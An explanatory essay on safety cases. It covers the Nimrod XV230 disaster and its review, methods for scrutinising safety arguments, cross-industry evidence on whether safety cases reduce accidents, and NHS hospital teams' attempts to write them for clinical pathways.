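The best-documented example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

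The fire started in a compartment of the lower fuselage, where the cross-feed duct, a very hot air pipe, ran close to the fuel system. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, and the next most likely source was a leaking coupling. An overflow could have happened without any part of the aircraft failing. The design itself was dangerous, and engineers had made it worse with changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. A fresh, systematic examination of the whole aircraft should have found this danger.

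The Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case for the Nimrod, and work on it was already under way when the ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the Nimrod review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

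*MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for aircraft, describes the errors in the result, some of which were plain mistakes about the aircraft.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression equipment protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely in flight to supply extra air conditioning |
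| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

The authors also missed a valve, just ahead of the compartment, that could expel fuel during refuelling. Earlier flights had shown that the fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints.

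Almost anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected the table. But Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work, and the review found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ, which was meant to be independent, signed without having read any of them. Haddon-Cave later said that this happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

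The project team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The safety case therefore influenced a decision for the worse, by giving the team a documented reason to leave the duct alone, even after a related duct on another Nimrod burst in November 2004. As the penicillamine example showed, the NHS risk matrix is open to the same mistake.

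*The Nimrod Review* blamed named managers at all three organisations, but it also examined decisions made above them, with a chapter on the reorganisations and cuts at the Ministry of Defence, whose logistics arm was trying to reduce its costs by 20% in five years. An internal report had warned in 1998 of low staffing and declining experience among those who kept the Nimrod flying. Under this pressure, people at every stage assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway, and treated the safety case as a form to fill in.

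Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, yet Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish them. He concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, and he recommended that the ministry keep the method with these changes:

- The armed forces and their regulator should write and maintain safety cases themselves instead of outsourcing them to industry.
- The people who fly and maintain the aircraft should have a major part in the work.
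- Each type of aircraft should have a single concise case, backed by a single risk register.
- The name should change to "risk case", because the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

The name did not last, and the military manual still calls the document a safety case. The document's top claim is still that the aircraft is safe to operate and is being operated safely, although Haddon-Cave had agreed with Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, that authors should claim only that "the risks are controlled". The lessons have spread further, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

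How much the Nimrod safety case counts against the method depends on what the method is compared with. Wilkinson calls it a seriously flawed model of a safety case and says Leveson relies on it too heavily. The same overstretched people, with the same belief in the aircraft, might not have done better with a checklist. But the defence that a method works when people do it properly has limits. Rae wrote that if a car is very safe below 40 miles an hour and everyone drives it at 50, at some point one has to stop calling it a safe car. He thinks well-made safety cases should be at least as good as prescriptive rules, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, made them well consistently.

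### Remedies

Appointing an independent adviser, the obvious remedy, does not guarantee proper scrutiny, since the Nimrod safety case nominally had one. Kelly argues that writing a safety case and finding flaws in one take different skills, and that organisations often lack people with the second. Several methods are meant to make the search for flaws more systematic.

One way to review a safety case is to check its argument for known fallacies. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of these, based partly on fallacies they found in real safety arguments. It includes circular reasoning, samples too small for the conclusion, and arguments from ignorance, in which a lack of evidence of danger is taken as evidence of safety. Arguing that an aircraft is safe because "it has flown for 30 years" is similar. Their work did not show how many of these errors a trained reviewer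 would catch using the taxonomy.

Another is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. In the invented example from the start, a barcode scanner rejected all 200 mismatched blood bags in a ward test. A report that the scanner had since let a patient on Ward 7 receive the wrong blood would count against the claim. If the testers had used a newer model than the ward's, that would undermine the evidence. If they had used only new wristbands, the result could be correct, but the step from it to the claim would be in doubt, because patients wear their wristbands in the shower. The author records each doubt and either explains how they resolved it or lists it as a residual doubt.

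A third approach separates the argument about safety from the argument about confidence. The safety argument explains how the hospital controls each hazard, and cites the scanner test. The confidence argument explains why readers should trust the test: it covered the right cases, and staff followed the procedure, tested the right version and reported the results accurately. Mixing the two arguments tends to produce a long document in which the hazards are hard to find, which was one of Haddon-Cave's complaints.

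Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, combines several of these ideas. Authors must search for defeaters as a routine part of the work, much as they keep a hazard log. They can also write a "countercase", an argument that the top claim is false, and see how far it gets. When they assess evidence, they consider the counterclaim as well as the claim. One way to do this is to compare how probable the evidence would be under each:

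strength of evidence = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the counterclaim is true)

Suppose the hospital claims that its scanner passes only 1 in 10,000 mismatched bags. A scanner that good would reject all 200 mismatched bags in the test about 98% of the time. The bad scanner mentioned earlier, which passes 1.5% of mismatches, would do so about 5% of the time. A perfect score is therefore about 20 times as likely from the claimed scanner, which makes it good evidence against a scanner as bad as the earlier one. But a scanner that passes 1 in 1,000 would also get a perfect score about 82% of the time. The claimed scanner is only 1.2 times as likely to get that score, so the test barely distinguishes it from one that is ten times worse. An author who checked only whether the result was consistent with the claim would miss this.

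Bloomfield and Rushby quantify an argument only after judging it logically sound. This seems wise, because some methods for calculating the top claim's probability can give unrealistic answers. Even a sound calculation would not have helped the Nimrod team, because they would have used a leak rate of one in a million hours.

Companies have begun to use some of these methods. BlackBerry QNX, which supplies software for embedded systems, describes two versions of the same argument in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. It prepared one in Goal Structuring Notation because outside auditors expected that format. It prepared the other as a Bayesian network, a probability model that can express doubt better than the notation can, to convince its own safety engineers. It has since added a form of reasoning that builds confidence by eliminating doubts. For instance, the engineers might accept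 that a team has had training but still question whether the training was any good.

### What researchers have tested

Most of these arguments imply testable predictions. In the mailing-list debate, Rae suggested measuring which errors reviewers are good or bad at spotting, and whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses. He also suggested telling some reviewers in advance that a system is probably safe, to see whether they find fewer faults than the others. He proposed that opponents in the dispute design a study together, as two psychologists had once done to settle a disagreement about goal-setting. He thought no one in the debate had the resources to answer the larger question of which form of regulation works best.

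Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work on safety cases at York, one of the method's main academic centres. They concede that there is little empirical evidence of what benefits safety cases deliver. They also write that critics' objections are plausible, and that many people question in conversation whether the work is worth its substantial cost.

The existing studies mostly address narrower questions. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety argument influences the argument's structure. This is relevant to the choice between diagrams and text, and to Kelly's warning that colourful diagrams make both author and reader overconfident. But even if notation changes the structure, it may not change how many errors a reviewer finds, let alone the decision about whether to use the system.

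The evidence for making arguments more mathematical is no better. In 2015 the NASA researcher Patrick Graydon surveyed twenty studies that proposed formal assurance arguments, which express some or all of their reasoning in symbolic logic. According to the summary of his survey in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024), most of the studies speculated about the benefits of formality without giving concrete proof.

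Odu and colleagues tested whether language models could write assurance cases, which could save people a lot of work. A case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents, and a first draft can take months. They converted patterns, which are templates based on earlier successful cases, into logical rules and asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, to produce cases that followed the rules. The models could do so, but they handled some of the finer relationships between elements poorly and did less well than human experts. Odu and colleagues recommended that people and models share the work. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these shortcomings are a poor guide to what models can do now.

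The experiment also measured only whether a safety case followed its template, a limit that a better model would not remove. The Nimrod's safety case would probably have passed such a test. A model working from the manufacturer's documents could have copied the non-existent fire suppression system into the right part of the template. Shahandashti and colleagues, also in 2024, instead asked GPT-4 Turbo to find defeaters in existing cases. That is closer to what the Nimrod team needed, which was someone to check the claim of one leak in a million hours against the maintenance records.

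## Reviews and interviews that compare industries

The industries with the longest experience of safety cases are a better guide to what happens when a whole industry has to produce them, because experiments on how people write and check safety cases can't show this. The Health Foundation, a British charity, paid for a wide comparison of these industries to inform healthcare. Warwick Medical School led the research, and the charity published the results in 2012 as *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*. Sujan and colleagues developed this work into their 2016 paper.

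The charity asked this question because its earlier research in seven NHS organisations had found that 13% to 19% of care processes fell short of the agreed standard, according to The Clinical Services Journal. It no longer thought hospitals should treat such variation as inevitable.

### How the team compared six industries

The team covered civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals, railways and carmaking, where interest in safety cases was recent. Between January and March 2011, experts in each industry reviewed its literature, using a common template that covered regulation, the history of safety cases in the industry, the types in use and the main lessons. Two other experts checked each review, and in March the team tested the findings at a workshop with people from industry and healthcare.

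These reviews were "rapid", a term with no agreed definition. They were meant to provide a usable summary within a reasonable time, and Sujan and colleagues accept that the experts may have missed material or shown some bias in judging it.

A design like this is good at showing how each regime works and what people in it complain about. When the same complaint comes up under different regulators and with different technologies, it is probably not specific to one industry. But the design can't show whether safety cases prevent accidents. The team looked only at fields and standards in which safety cases already played an important part, so it had no similar industries without them to compare.

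Two members of the team also had professional ties to safety cases. Tim Kelly had helped to develop Goal Structuring Notation, and Robin Bloomfield worked at Adelard, which sells software for writing safety cases. The 2012 report suggested that hospitals could use that software. If anything, these ties make the team's open admission that evidence was lacking more persuasive.

The table gives the main findings for each industry, as Sujan and colleagues summarise them.

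| Industry | How safety cases worked in practice | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaking | A new international standard, ISO 26262, had increased interest. Many safety cases mainly described the development process, and some were bulky and repeated other documents | No published evidence, and no agreement in the industry on their value |
| Civil aviation | Regulators assessed aircraft and ground systems in different ways. Readers needed more knowledge of the design than a report could easily give them | None reported |
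| Defence | More than 15 years of good and bad examples. The Ministry of Defence was customer, operator, regulator and owner at once | In the bad examples, safety cases did not influence practice |
| Nuclear | The regulator published detailed principles and guides on what a safety case should contain | None reported |
| Petrochemicals | Reports often ran to several hundred pages and took up a lot of staff time | Little published evidence of better safety |
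| Railways | The company in charge of the track approved the train operators' safety cases | Little published evidence; accident rates continued to fall |

The nuclear industry had the clearest rules and the longest experience. Its regulator wants safety cases to be intelligible, valid, complete, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced and forward looking. It had found common shortcomings in all eight qualities. The industry also changes slowly, so a long document is easier to keep accurate than it would be in a hospital that replaces software and staff every year.

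### Problems the industries shared

Industries mostly adopted safety cases because a regulator or major customer demanded them, often after a disaster. Even then, companies and inspectors had to learn what a good safety case looked like. HSE acknowledged that the newer chemical industry rules had created difficulties, particularly over how a company could show that it had done everything "reasonably practicable".

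Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors, including carmaking, had only vague criteria for accepting a safety case, and that the criteria varied a great deal between sectors. Researchers had contributed to the problem by working more on how to write safety cases than on how to review them. Writers had templates and two established notations, while methods for reviewers were only starting to appear.

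Longer reports were harder to review. In the petrochemical industry, reports grew because the company had to demonstrate that each risk was as low as reasonably practicable. Companies could hire consultants to cope with the work, but according to the review, the consultants might supply a standard report without involving the people who ran the plant. Another question in the review was whether work on the report could distract staff from running the plant day to day.

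Upkeep suffered for similar reasons. British chemical sites must revise their safety reports every five years, or sooner after a significant change. The trade magazine SHP reported that most companies wait until the five-year deadline approaches before "dusting off" the report. Companies usually have a system for noticing big changes, such as a new product or a large building project, but small changes to equipment or staffing are easier to miss. By the fourth year, the report may no longer describe the plant accurately to a manager who consults it.

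The defence review described a related failure, in which people maintained the safety argument instead of keeping the system safe. The Nimrod safety case was the extreme example.

### Have accident rates fallen?

When The Clinical Services Journal presented the 2012 report to hospital managers, it wrote that similar approaches had "already proved to be effective tools" in other industries. In their 2016 paper, however, Sujan and colleagues wrote that industries had adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sensible, without empirical evidence that it worked. Apart from anecdotes and mostly academic case studies, they found no evidence that regulation was more effective with safety cases than without them.

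The British chemical industry offers the most direct test. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) came into force in April 1999. Sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, called "top tier" sites, must write a safety report showing that they have taken all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their effects. BIS, then the government's business department, noted in a review of enforcement that the authorities must assess these reports and can prohibit operations if the measures are seriously deficient.

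A year after the rules began, HSE admitted they appeared to have had no significant effect on the number of serious accidents, according to Brightmine's *COMAH Regulations leave accident rates undisturbed*. HSE still expected an effect in the medium term. One year was too soon to judge, because sites new to the top tier did not have to submit their reports until February 2002.

HSE published a fuller study in 2006, *Impact evaluation of the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999*. It estimated the costs and benefits of the regulations and compared them with the government's forecasts, but did not try to explain why some sites performed better than others. According to Sujan and colleagues, it concluded that there was no direct evidence that the regulations had reduced the risk of accidents.

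This is weaker evidence against safety cases than it appears, because COMAH replaced the 1984 rules, which already required safety reports from the most hazardous sites. For those sites, the comparison of the years before and after 1999 is between a looser and a stricter version of the method, so it can't show what would have happened without safety reports.

Major accidents are also too rare for their numbers to show much about whether safety reports work. Suppose that each of 120 sites has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, and that writing a safety report halves it. Over five years, the expected number of accidents across all the sites falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The chance of having none rises from about 55% to 74%, so five years without an accident would be the most likely result whether or not the reports worked.

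HSE understood this problem. *COMAH Safety Report Regime* (Thomas, 2003), an HSE paper on how to evaluate the rules, proposed also tracking lesser incidents, enforcement notices and prosecutions. These are more common, but many reported injuries come from slips and trips, which have little to do with the risk of a tank exploding.

Safety cases were introduced on Britain's railways at the same time as privatisation. A 2007 study by Evans suggested that significant train accidents per mile travelled continued to fall steadily throughout the change. Sujan and colleagues think it likely that safety cases helped to maintain this trend while the break-up of British Rail threatened it. This is possible, but it assumes that two opposite effects roughly cancelled out, and nobody measured either. The figures would look the same if neither privatisation nor safety cases had made much difference. Elsewhere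 in the same summary, Sujan and colleagues say only that safety cases may have helped, and that their effect would be very hard to isolate.

The evidence from Australia and New Zealand is more favourable but less direct. *Has the Safety Case Failed?*, a 2010 conference paper by Fitzgerald, Breen and Patrick, covers offshore oil and gas. According to Sujan and colleagues' summary, companies had implemented safety cases imperfectly, but the sector still accepted them as the most effective way to manage safety. This acceptance is some evidence, since people who work on a platform know things that accident statistics don't show, but it is still an opinion about effectiveness from a sector where safety cases were already normal practice.

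### The aircraft example

A safety case is not necessary for a very good safety record. The strongest example is aircraft certification, which does not require a safety case even though airliners have extremely low accident rates. Sujan and colleagues say the same of some American defence systems. A safety case might still help an industry with a worse record.

It is harder to tell what other industries could copy from aviation's alternative to safety cases. In *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby writes that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, seems to work, since flaws in how programmers implemented the requirements have caused no incidents. But he adds that "we don't really know why" it works. Part of the difficulty is that DO-178C covers only whether the software meets its requirements, while other standards cover whether those requirements are safe.

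This ignorance will matter more as aircraft become more autonomous and air and ground systems more closely linked. The previous revision of the standard took ten years. Rushby suggests that assurance cases might help people understand the method and adapt it.

The aircraft example is a good reason not to assume that hospitals need safety cases, but hospitals have no prescriptive standard with a comparable record to use instead.

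### Did companies do anything differently?

The effect of safety cases on accident rates is hard to measure. A safety case might lead a company to fit a valve that prevents a disaster 30 years later, and no study would detect the benefit. Researchers can more easily find out whether the company fitted the valve because of the safety case.

HSE had a good opportunity to find out when COMAH moved about 120 sites into the top tier for the first time. Thomas describes HSE's plan to compare these sites with established top-tier sites and with lower-tier sites, which did not have to write safety reports. HSE would concentrate on sites just above and just below the threshold, since these should face similar problems. A consultancy, Entec, ran the survey so that operators could criticise the regime anonymously. HSE also planned to question about 45 inspectors and check their accounts against the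 operators'.

HSE's *Safety report regime* gives the results of the operator survey. Entec sent questionnaires to 303 sites. Half replied, including 66% of the newcomers, and 43 interviews followed. Of these sites, 90% had changed some of their arrangements for major accident hazards as a result of COMAH, and 55% said that without COMAH the changes would not have happened or would have taken much longer. Even if the 55% refers only to sites that made changes, about half of the whole group credited COMAH with making a difference.

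This is the best evidence in the cross-industry literature that safety cases change decisions, because managers reported both what their sites had done and what they would have done without the rules. But they had to guess the second part, just after large, expensive work that they might want to justify or complain about. They were also judging COMAH as a whole, not just safety cases, and top-tier sites face the strictest of its other requirements too. The 90% figure does not distinguish a new shutdown system from a revised procedure.

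The survey also found that writing a report helped sites to identify systematically where they needed changes, but could delay those changes. For instance, a site might put off an obvious improvement until the whole report was finished. The cost to industry was significant, and HSE called the judgement on value for money "finely balanced".

Specific examples of changed decisions are much rarer than percentages. Sujan and colleagues name no design or operating decision that a safety case changed in any of the six industries. Wilkinson's two offshore examples, the relocated living quarters and the £6 million of pipework modifications, are still the clearest.

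### What practitioners say

Interviews could fill this gap, since engineers should remember when an argument made them redesign something. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people with six to 25 years of experience for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). The interviewees included software developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from an American federal agency, and their work covered cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft. The team had invited 45 people, partly through personal contacts and safety conferences, so those who agreed may well have been more interested in assurance cases than most engineers.

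Seven of the nine valued safety cases for communication. One assessor said they let the agency tell a manufacturer more precisely what was wrong with a submission. Three described the safety case as a framework for more rigorous thinking. A safety analyst recalled that writing down an assumption led to the question, "But do we have evidence that it is true?" Supporters hope safety cases will prompt such questions, but the analyst did not say what the team changed when the answer was no.

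The participants also rated each benefit from 1 to 5. Communication and clearer thinking both averaged 3.86, help with new systems that no regulation yet covered averaged 3.71, and ease of use averaged 3.14. These differences mean little because there were so few participants that one person changing a rating by one point would have moved the average by more than 0.1.

The participants' complaints matched those in the review. The worst problem was navigating a large safety case, followed by keeping it up to date as the software changed. Some participants also worried that letting manufacturers design their own argument would allow them to leave out awkward subjects.

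Seven participants recommended starting the safety case early and updating it often. An academic researcher said that constructing it "should drive design choices and decisions that support system safety". This is a recommendation, and Cheng and colleagues do not report a design that changed in this way. They also note that the literature often recommends starting early and involving a range of experts, but that people rarely do so in practice.

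Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as success. In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) classified twelve uses of assurance cases from a range of fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. They published a second report in 2017, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. An assessor might think a safety case works if it makes a submission easier to follow, and an engineer might think so if it exposes a bad assumption. For a passenger or patient, it might work only if someone then fixes the problem. The practitioners Cheng and colleagues interviewed talked most about submissions becoming easier to follow.

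### Why healthcare was advised to start with the risks

The 2012 report's outline of a hospital safety case shows the reason for the report's caution about asking hospitals to prove that they were safe. According to The Clinical Services Journal, the top claim was that giving patients fluids through infusion devices in a particular department was acceptably safe. The hospital would interview nurses, doctors, pharmacists and device manufacturers, divide the work into tasks, and hold a workshop on what could go wrong with each one. A hospital with some training could do all of this, but the outline first required a definition of "acceptably safe", which healthcare still lacked.

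Sujan and colleagues doubted that hospitals could simply borrow industry's test that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The NHS has to care for an ageing population with increasingly complex needs while limiting the cost to taxpayers, so it might not be able to afford so strict a test. The Health Foundation, a charity, later funded a Warwick study, completed in spring 2016, of how five other industries make decisions about reducing risk. The charity observed that healthcare regulators and providers had few clear principles for making these decisions.

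The NHS also has several regulators with overlapping responsibilities. Some require hospitals to follow risk management standards, while others rely on inspections and data about past harm. A hospital that wrote a safety case would not know which of them it had to convince, or whether their inspectors could judge the argument.

Sujan and colleagues therefore advised hospitals to begin with an account of known risks. For example, a ward that recorded that its nurses sometimes set up pumps from memory would be less tempted to play down the problem, because the document would not have to end with a claim of safety. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) makes the related point that staff may find it less daunting to discuss hypothetical failures than real ones, because nobody is to blame for a failure that has not happened.

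Over time, healthcare could develop its own idea of acceptable risk, and regulators could coordinate their methods and learn to assess arguments. Demanding proof of safety would make little sense before then. Liberati (2023), writing after hospitals had tried safety cases, also thought they might need modification for healthcare, particularly if regulators were to use them.

The advice is sensible, but it conflicts with another of the review's findings. Regulators' demands were a major reason companies in other industries adopted safety cases, and the petrochemical review expressed doubt that sites would keep up the effort without them. A hospital that voluntarily writes an account of its risks is under no such pressure to finish it, update it or act on it. The 2012 report recommended pilot studies in areas of known risk to patients, developed from the bottom up with clinicians' support.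 It suggested judging their success by better communication and more involvement by clinicians, but a pilot could achieve both without changing how patients were treated.

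## Observation: hospital teams that wrote safety cases for patient care

When the Health Foundation published that advice in 2012, it was already funding hospitals to try safety cases on their own services. Its Safer Clinical Systems programme ran from 2011 to 2016 and involved nine NHS hospitals. In each one, a team of clinicians and managers chose a clinical pathway, the series of steps in some part of a patient's care. The team looked for hazards in the pathway, tried to control them and wrote a safety case for the hospital's leaders.

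In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) call this the first documented attempt to apply the method to clinical pathways. Their evaluation appeared online in September 2023, more than seven years after the last interviews, and in print in February 2024.

### Nine hospitals and their pathways

A team at the University of Warwick developed the approach in an earlier phase, from 2008 to 2010, by adapting methods from hazardous industries. Eight hospitals, seven in England and one in Scotland, tested it from 2011 to 2014. Five of them and one new hospital took part in an extension from 2014 to 2016. According to the Health Foundation's *Safer Clinical Systems programme*, the first projects focused on prescribing and the handover of clinical information.

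| Hospital | Project, 2011–14 | Project, 2014–16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medication for people with Parkinson's disease as they move between GP and hospital care | Recognising and treating blood clots in surgical patients |
| 2 | Prescribing for acutely ill patients between the emergency department and the admissions unit | Accuracy of prescriptions in the admissions unit |
| 3 | Handover between services for children with complex illnesses | Recognising and treating sepsis in the emergency department |
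| 4 | Handover between daytime and out-of-hours teams | Refining the safety case method and trying it on surgery |
| 5 | Prescribing errors in the acute medical unit | Checking medicines at admission and discharge |
| 6 | Shared care of kidney patients having surgery | Did not take part |
| 7 | Prescribing for patients entering the acute admissions unit | Did not take part |
| 8 | Unplanned readmissions of patients aged 75 or over | Did not take part |
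| 9 | Did not take part | Managing medication, particularly in sepsis, and testing safety cases as a form of assurance |

The Parkinson's project shows how the teams were meant to work. People with the disease need their drugs on time, and delays can contribute to falls and dehydration. Maxwell and Marciano, two Health Foundation employees, wrote in the Health Service Journal in early 2013 that a team in Bath followed the medication from the patient's home to the ward and back. The team divided the process into tasks, asked how each could fail, and agreed controls for the hazards behind the highest risks. It then began collecting data to see whether the controls made the process more reliable.

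During the first three years, clinicians and other experts advised the hospitals. The teams also received in-person training, a manual and telephone support, and had to report their progress regularly. They received less help during the extension because the programme expected them to build on what they had learned.

Teams were supposed to write their safety cases in much the same format as those in industry. They would describe the pathway, its main hazards and the controls, then make a "safety claim" about how safe the pathway now was. In a "confidence argument", they would explain how they had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Safety engineers instead use "confidence argument" to mean an argument about how far to trust the evidence.

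The teams wrote the safety cases for the hospital's executives and board. No regulator had asked for the documents or would base any decision on them.

### Good descriptions, weak claims

Liberati and colleagues conducted 143 interviews and more than 850 hours of observation. Only 15 interviews were with executives or board members, and only five of those took place before the extension. The study therefore provides better evidence about what it was like to write a safety case than about what boards did with one.

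The programme should have produced 14 safety cases, but one hospital in the extension never completed its own. Not all of the other 13 included every figure in this table.

| | Median | Range | Safety cases with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages, without summary and appendices | 20 | 14–40 | 13 |
| Pages in the whole submission | 43 | 14–360 | 13 |
| Hazards or ways to fail | 22 | 5–99 | 11 |
| "High-risk" hazards | 7.5 | 4–36 | 8 |
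| Interventions chosen | 7 | 2–40 | 11 |
| Measures for tracking progress | 5.5 | 3–13 | 12 |

These safety cases were fairly short by the standards of the petrochemical industry. The range from 5 to 99 hazards probably reflects how finely each team divided its pathway as well as how dangerous the pathway was. The typical safety case had about three times as many hazards as interventions, but one intervention, such as adding a pharmacist to a ward, can reduce several risks at once, so teams may have addressed more than a third of the hazards.

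The search for hazards seems to have worked, and some of the hazards were new to the teams. Staff who had spent years in the same hospital discovered steps in their patients' care that they hadn't known about, and one participant called the experience "quite an eye-opener". This is an advantage over the Nimrod safety case, which was written with almost no help from the people who flew or repaired the aircraft.

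The teams had much more trouble arguing that their pathways were safe. None of the 13 safety cases made an unambiguous safety claim supported by a strong confidence argument, and none explicitly discussed whether the risks were ALARP. Instead of making a safety claim, some teams listed what they had done during the project. Others compared the risk from each hazard before and after their changes, without drawing a conclusion about the pathway as a whole. One participant found the document a "really good repository" of the project's work but doubted that people used it to prove the pathway was safe.

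One team found 99 ways for its pathway to fail. It reported that reliability was still below an acceptable level and that the pathway needed a radical redesign. This report hardly fits the usual definition of a safety case, because it argues that the system is not safe enough. But a board needs to know if that is true. Other hospital teams were more guarded about the remaining risks.

Liberati and colleagues suggest that the claims were weak because teams lacked help from safety scientists and because many of the hazards were beyond their power to fix. A ward team can't easily argue that it has done everything reasonably practicable if the obvious remedy is more nurses and it has no money to hire them.

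Teams also struggled to decide where a pathway began and ended. A typical one included dozens of pieces of technology, guidelines and meetings. Teams could assess an infusion pump or a guideline separately, but they found it much harder to work out how all the risks combined. Most teams produced something close to the account of known risks that Sujan and colleagues recommended to hospitals in 2016.

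### What the teams changed

Teams could deal with some of the hazards themselves, particularly poor communication, badly planned services and confusion about who was responsible for a task. Most hospitals introduced some controls for these.

In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) used a ranking from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health to sort the 42 controls that four hospitals planned during the extension. The ranking puts removing or replacing a hazard near the top, followed by engineering controls and then "administrative" controls such as training and new procedures, which rely on people to behave differently.

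Of the 42 controls, 35 were administrative, such as a trolley of equipment for treating sepsis, twice-daily briefings and more hours for ward pharmacists. Six were engineering controls, including prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. Only one replaced a hazard. A team working to prevent blood clots found three forms of mechanical treatment in use across the hospital and chose to replace the old pumps with a single standard device.

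The pumps are the clearest example from the programme of a hazard analysis leading to a specific decision. The team made that decision because of what it found while examining the pathway, before the safety case was finished. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit of a safety case from the analysis alone.

Overall, though, 83% of the teams' controls were administrative, close to the 78% that an earlier review found among controls healthcare organisations proposed after investigating incidents. Looking for hazards in advance seems to have led staff to much the same remedies as investigating incidents.

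These remedies may not be weak. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods argue that the ranking suits healthcare poorly because it treats all training as alike and ignores how well a control fits its hazard. An example in Illingworth's *Continuous improvement of patient safety* (2015) supports their argument. Southmead Hospital introduced a one-day course in which maternity staff practised emergencies together. The ranking would class the course as a weak control, but injuries to babies from lack of oxygen fell by half after it was introduced.

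Two of the six hospitals in the extension introduced no controls. They were hospitals 4 and 9, the two that had set out to develop the safety case method itself, according to the site records in *A mixed-methods study of challenges experienced by clinical teams in measuring improvement* (Woodcock, Liberati and Dixon-Woods, 2019). Both stalled after diagnosing their hazards. Only one hospital in the extension failed to submit a safety case, so at least one of these two must have written one without introducing any controls.

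### Taking the problem to the board

All the hospitals found hazards that front-line staff could not remove, such as low staffing. Some teams tried to reduce the risk locally, while others accepted that they could do little. An observer at one meeting noted that staff had discussed useful changes but hadn't bothered to write some down because they knew those changes would be impossible.

Other teams used the safety case to request resources, including the unsolved problems in the hope that the hospital's leaders would respond. A participant called one team brave for going to the board and "telling you that our processes are unsafe". Another participant expected senior managers to "feel pressure to deliver" because they had supported the project.

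Some leaders welcomed this. One said it would be easier to respond to a safety case than to the other quality and safety data they received, and that the hospital would always give priority to an unsafe part of its system, whatever the pressure on costs. Another could not see how a safety case differed from the hospital's risk register, which already listed risks and what the hospital was doing about them.

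The leader's question was fair, since risk registers were already common. The Health Foundation surveyed more than 200 NHS patient safety leads, and Illingworth reports that four out of five had risk registers. Yet more than a quarter thought their organisation was not effective at noticing emerging problems or anticipating future ones. A careful study of one pathway might find hazards that a register had missed, but the leader was asking what the hospital would then do differently.

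Often the leaders couldn't do much either. A board might find money for a few more nurses, but it could not by itself make its computers work with those of other organisations, or find care outside the hospital for every patient who was ready to leave. Liberati and colleagues give no example of a board that hired staff or replaced a computer system because of a safety case. Writing for the Health Foundation in 2015, Illingworth called such problems "big and hairy" and argued that the most intractable ones needed nationally coordinated solutions.

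Leaders also had to choose between addressing harms that a team had predicted and harms that had already happened. Their hospitals relied mainly on incident reports and investigations, so a hazard that had hurt someone could easily take priority over one that a team had only predicted. One leader compared this to how councils pay for pedestrian crossings: "You're waiting for the fatality to occur."

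Incident reports are a poor guide to rare, serious hazards. If a hazard kills one patient in a hospital every 20 years on average, there is about a 78% chance that it will kill nobody there in any five-year period, so the hospital's recent reports would probably not show a death from it. A hospital with 20 such hazards would still lose one patient a year on average, usually to a cause that had killed nobody there in the previous five years. Waiting for an incident before acting does have an advantage, because an incident proves that a hazard can cause harm, whereas a thorough team can find 99 possible failures in a single pathway without knowing which of them matter most.

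A safety case could help with this only if it gave a believable estimate of how likely each harm was. Liberati and colleagues call for a better way of setting priorities and warn that risk matrices may be flawed. In the penicillamine example, equally defensible scores led to different decisions, which supports their warning.

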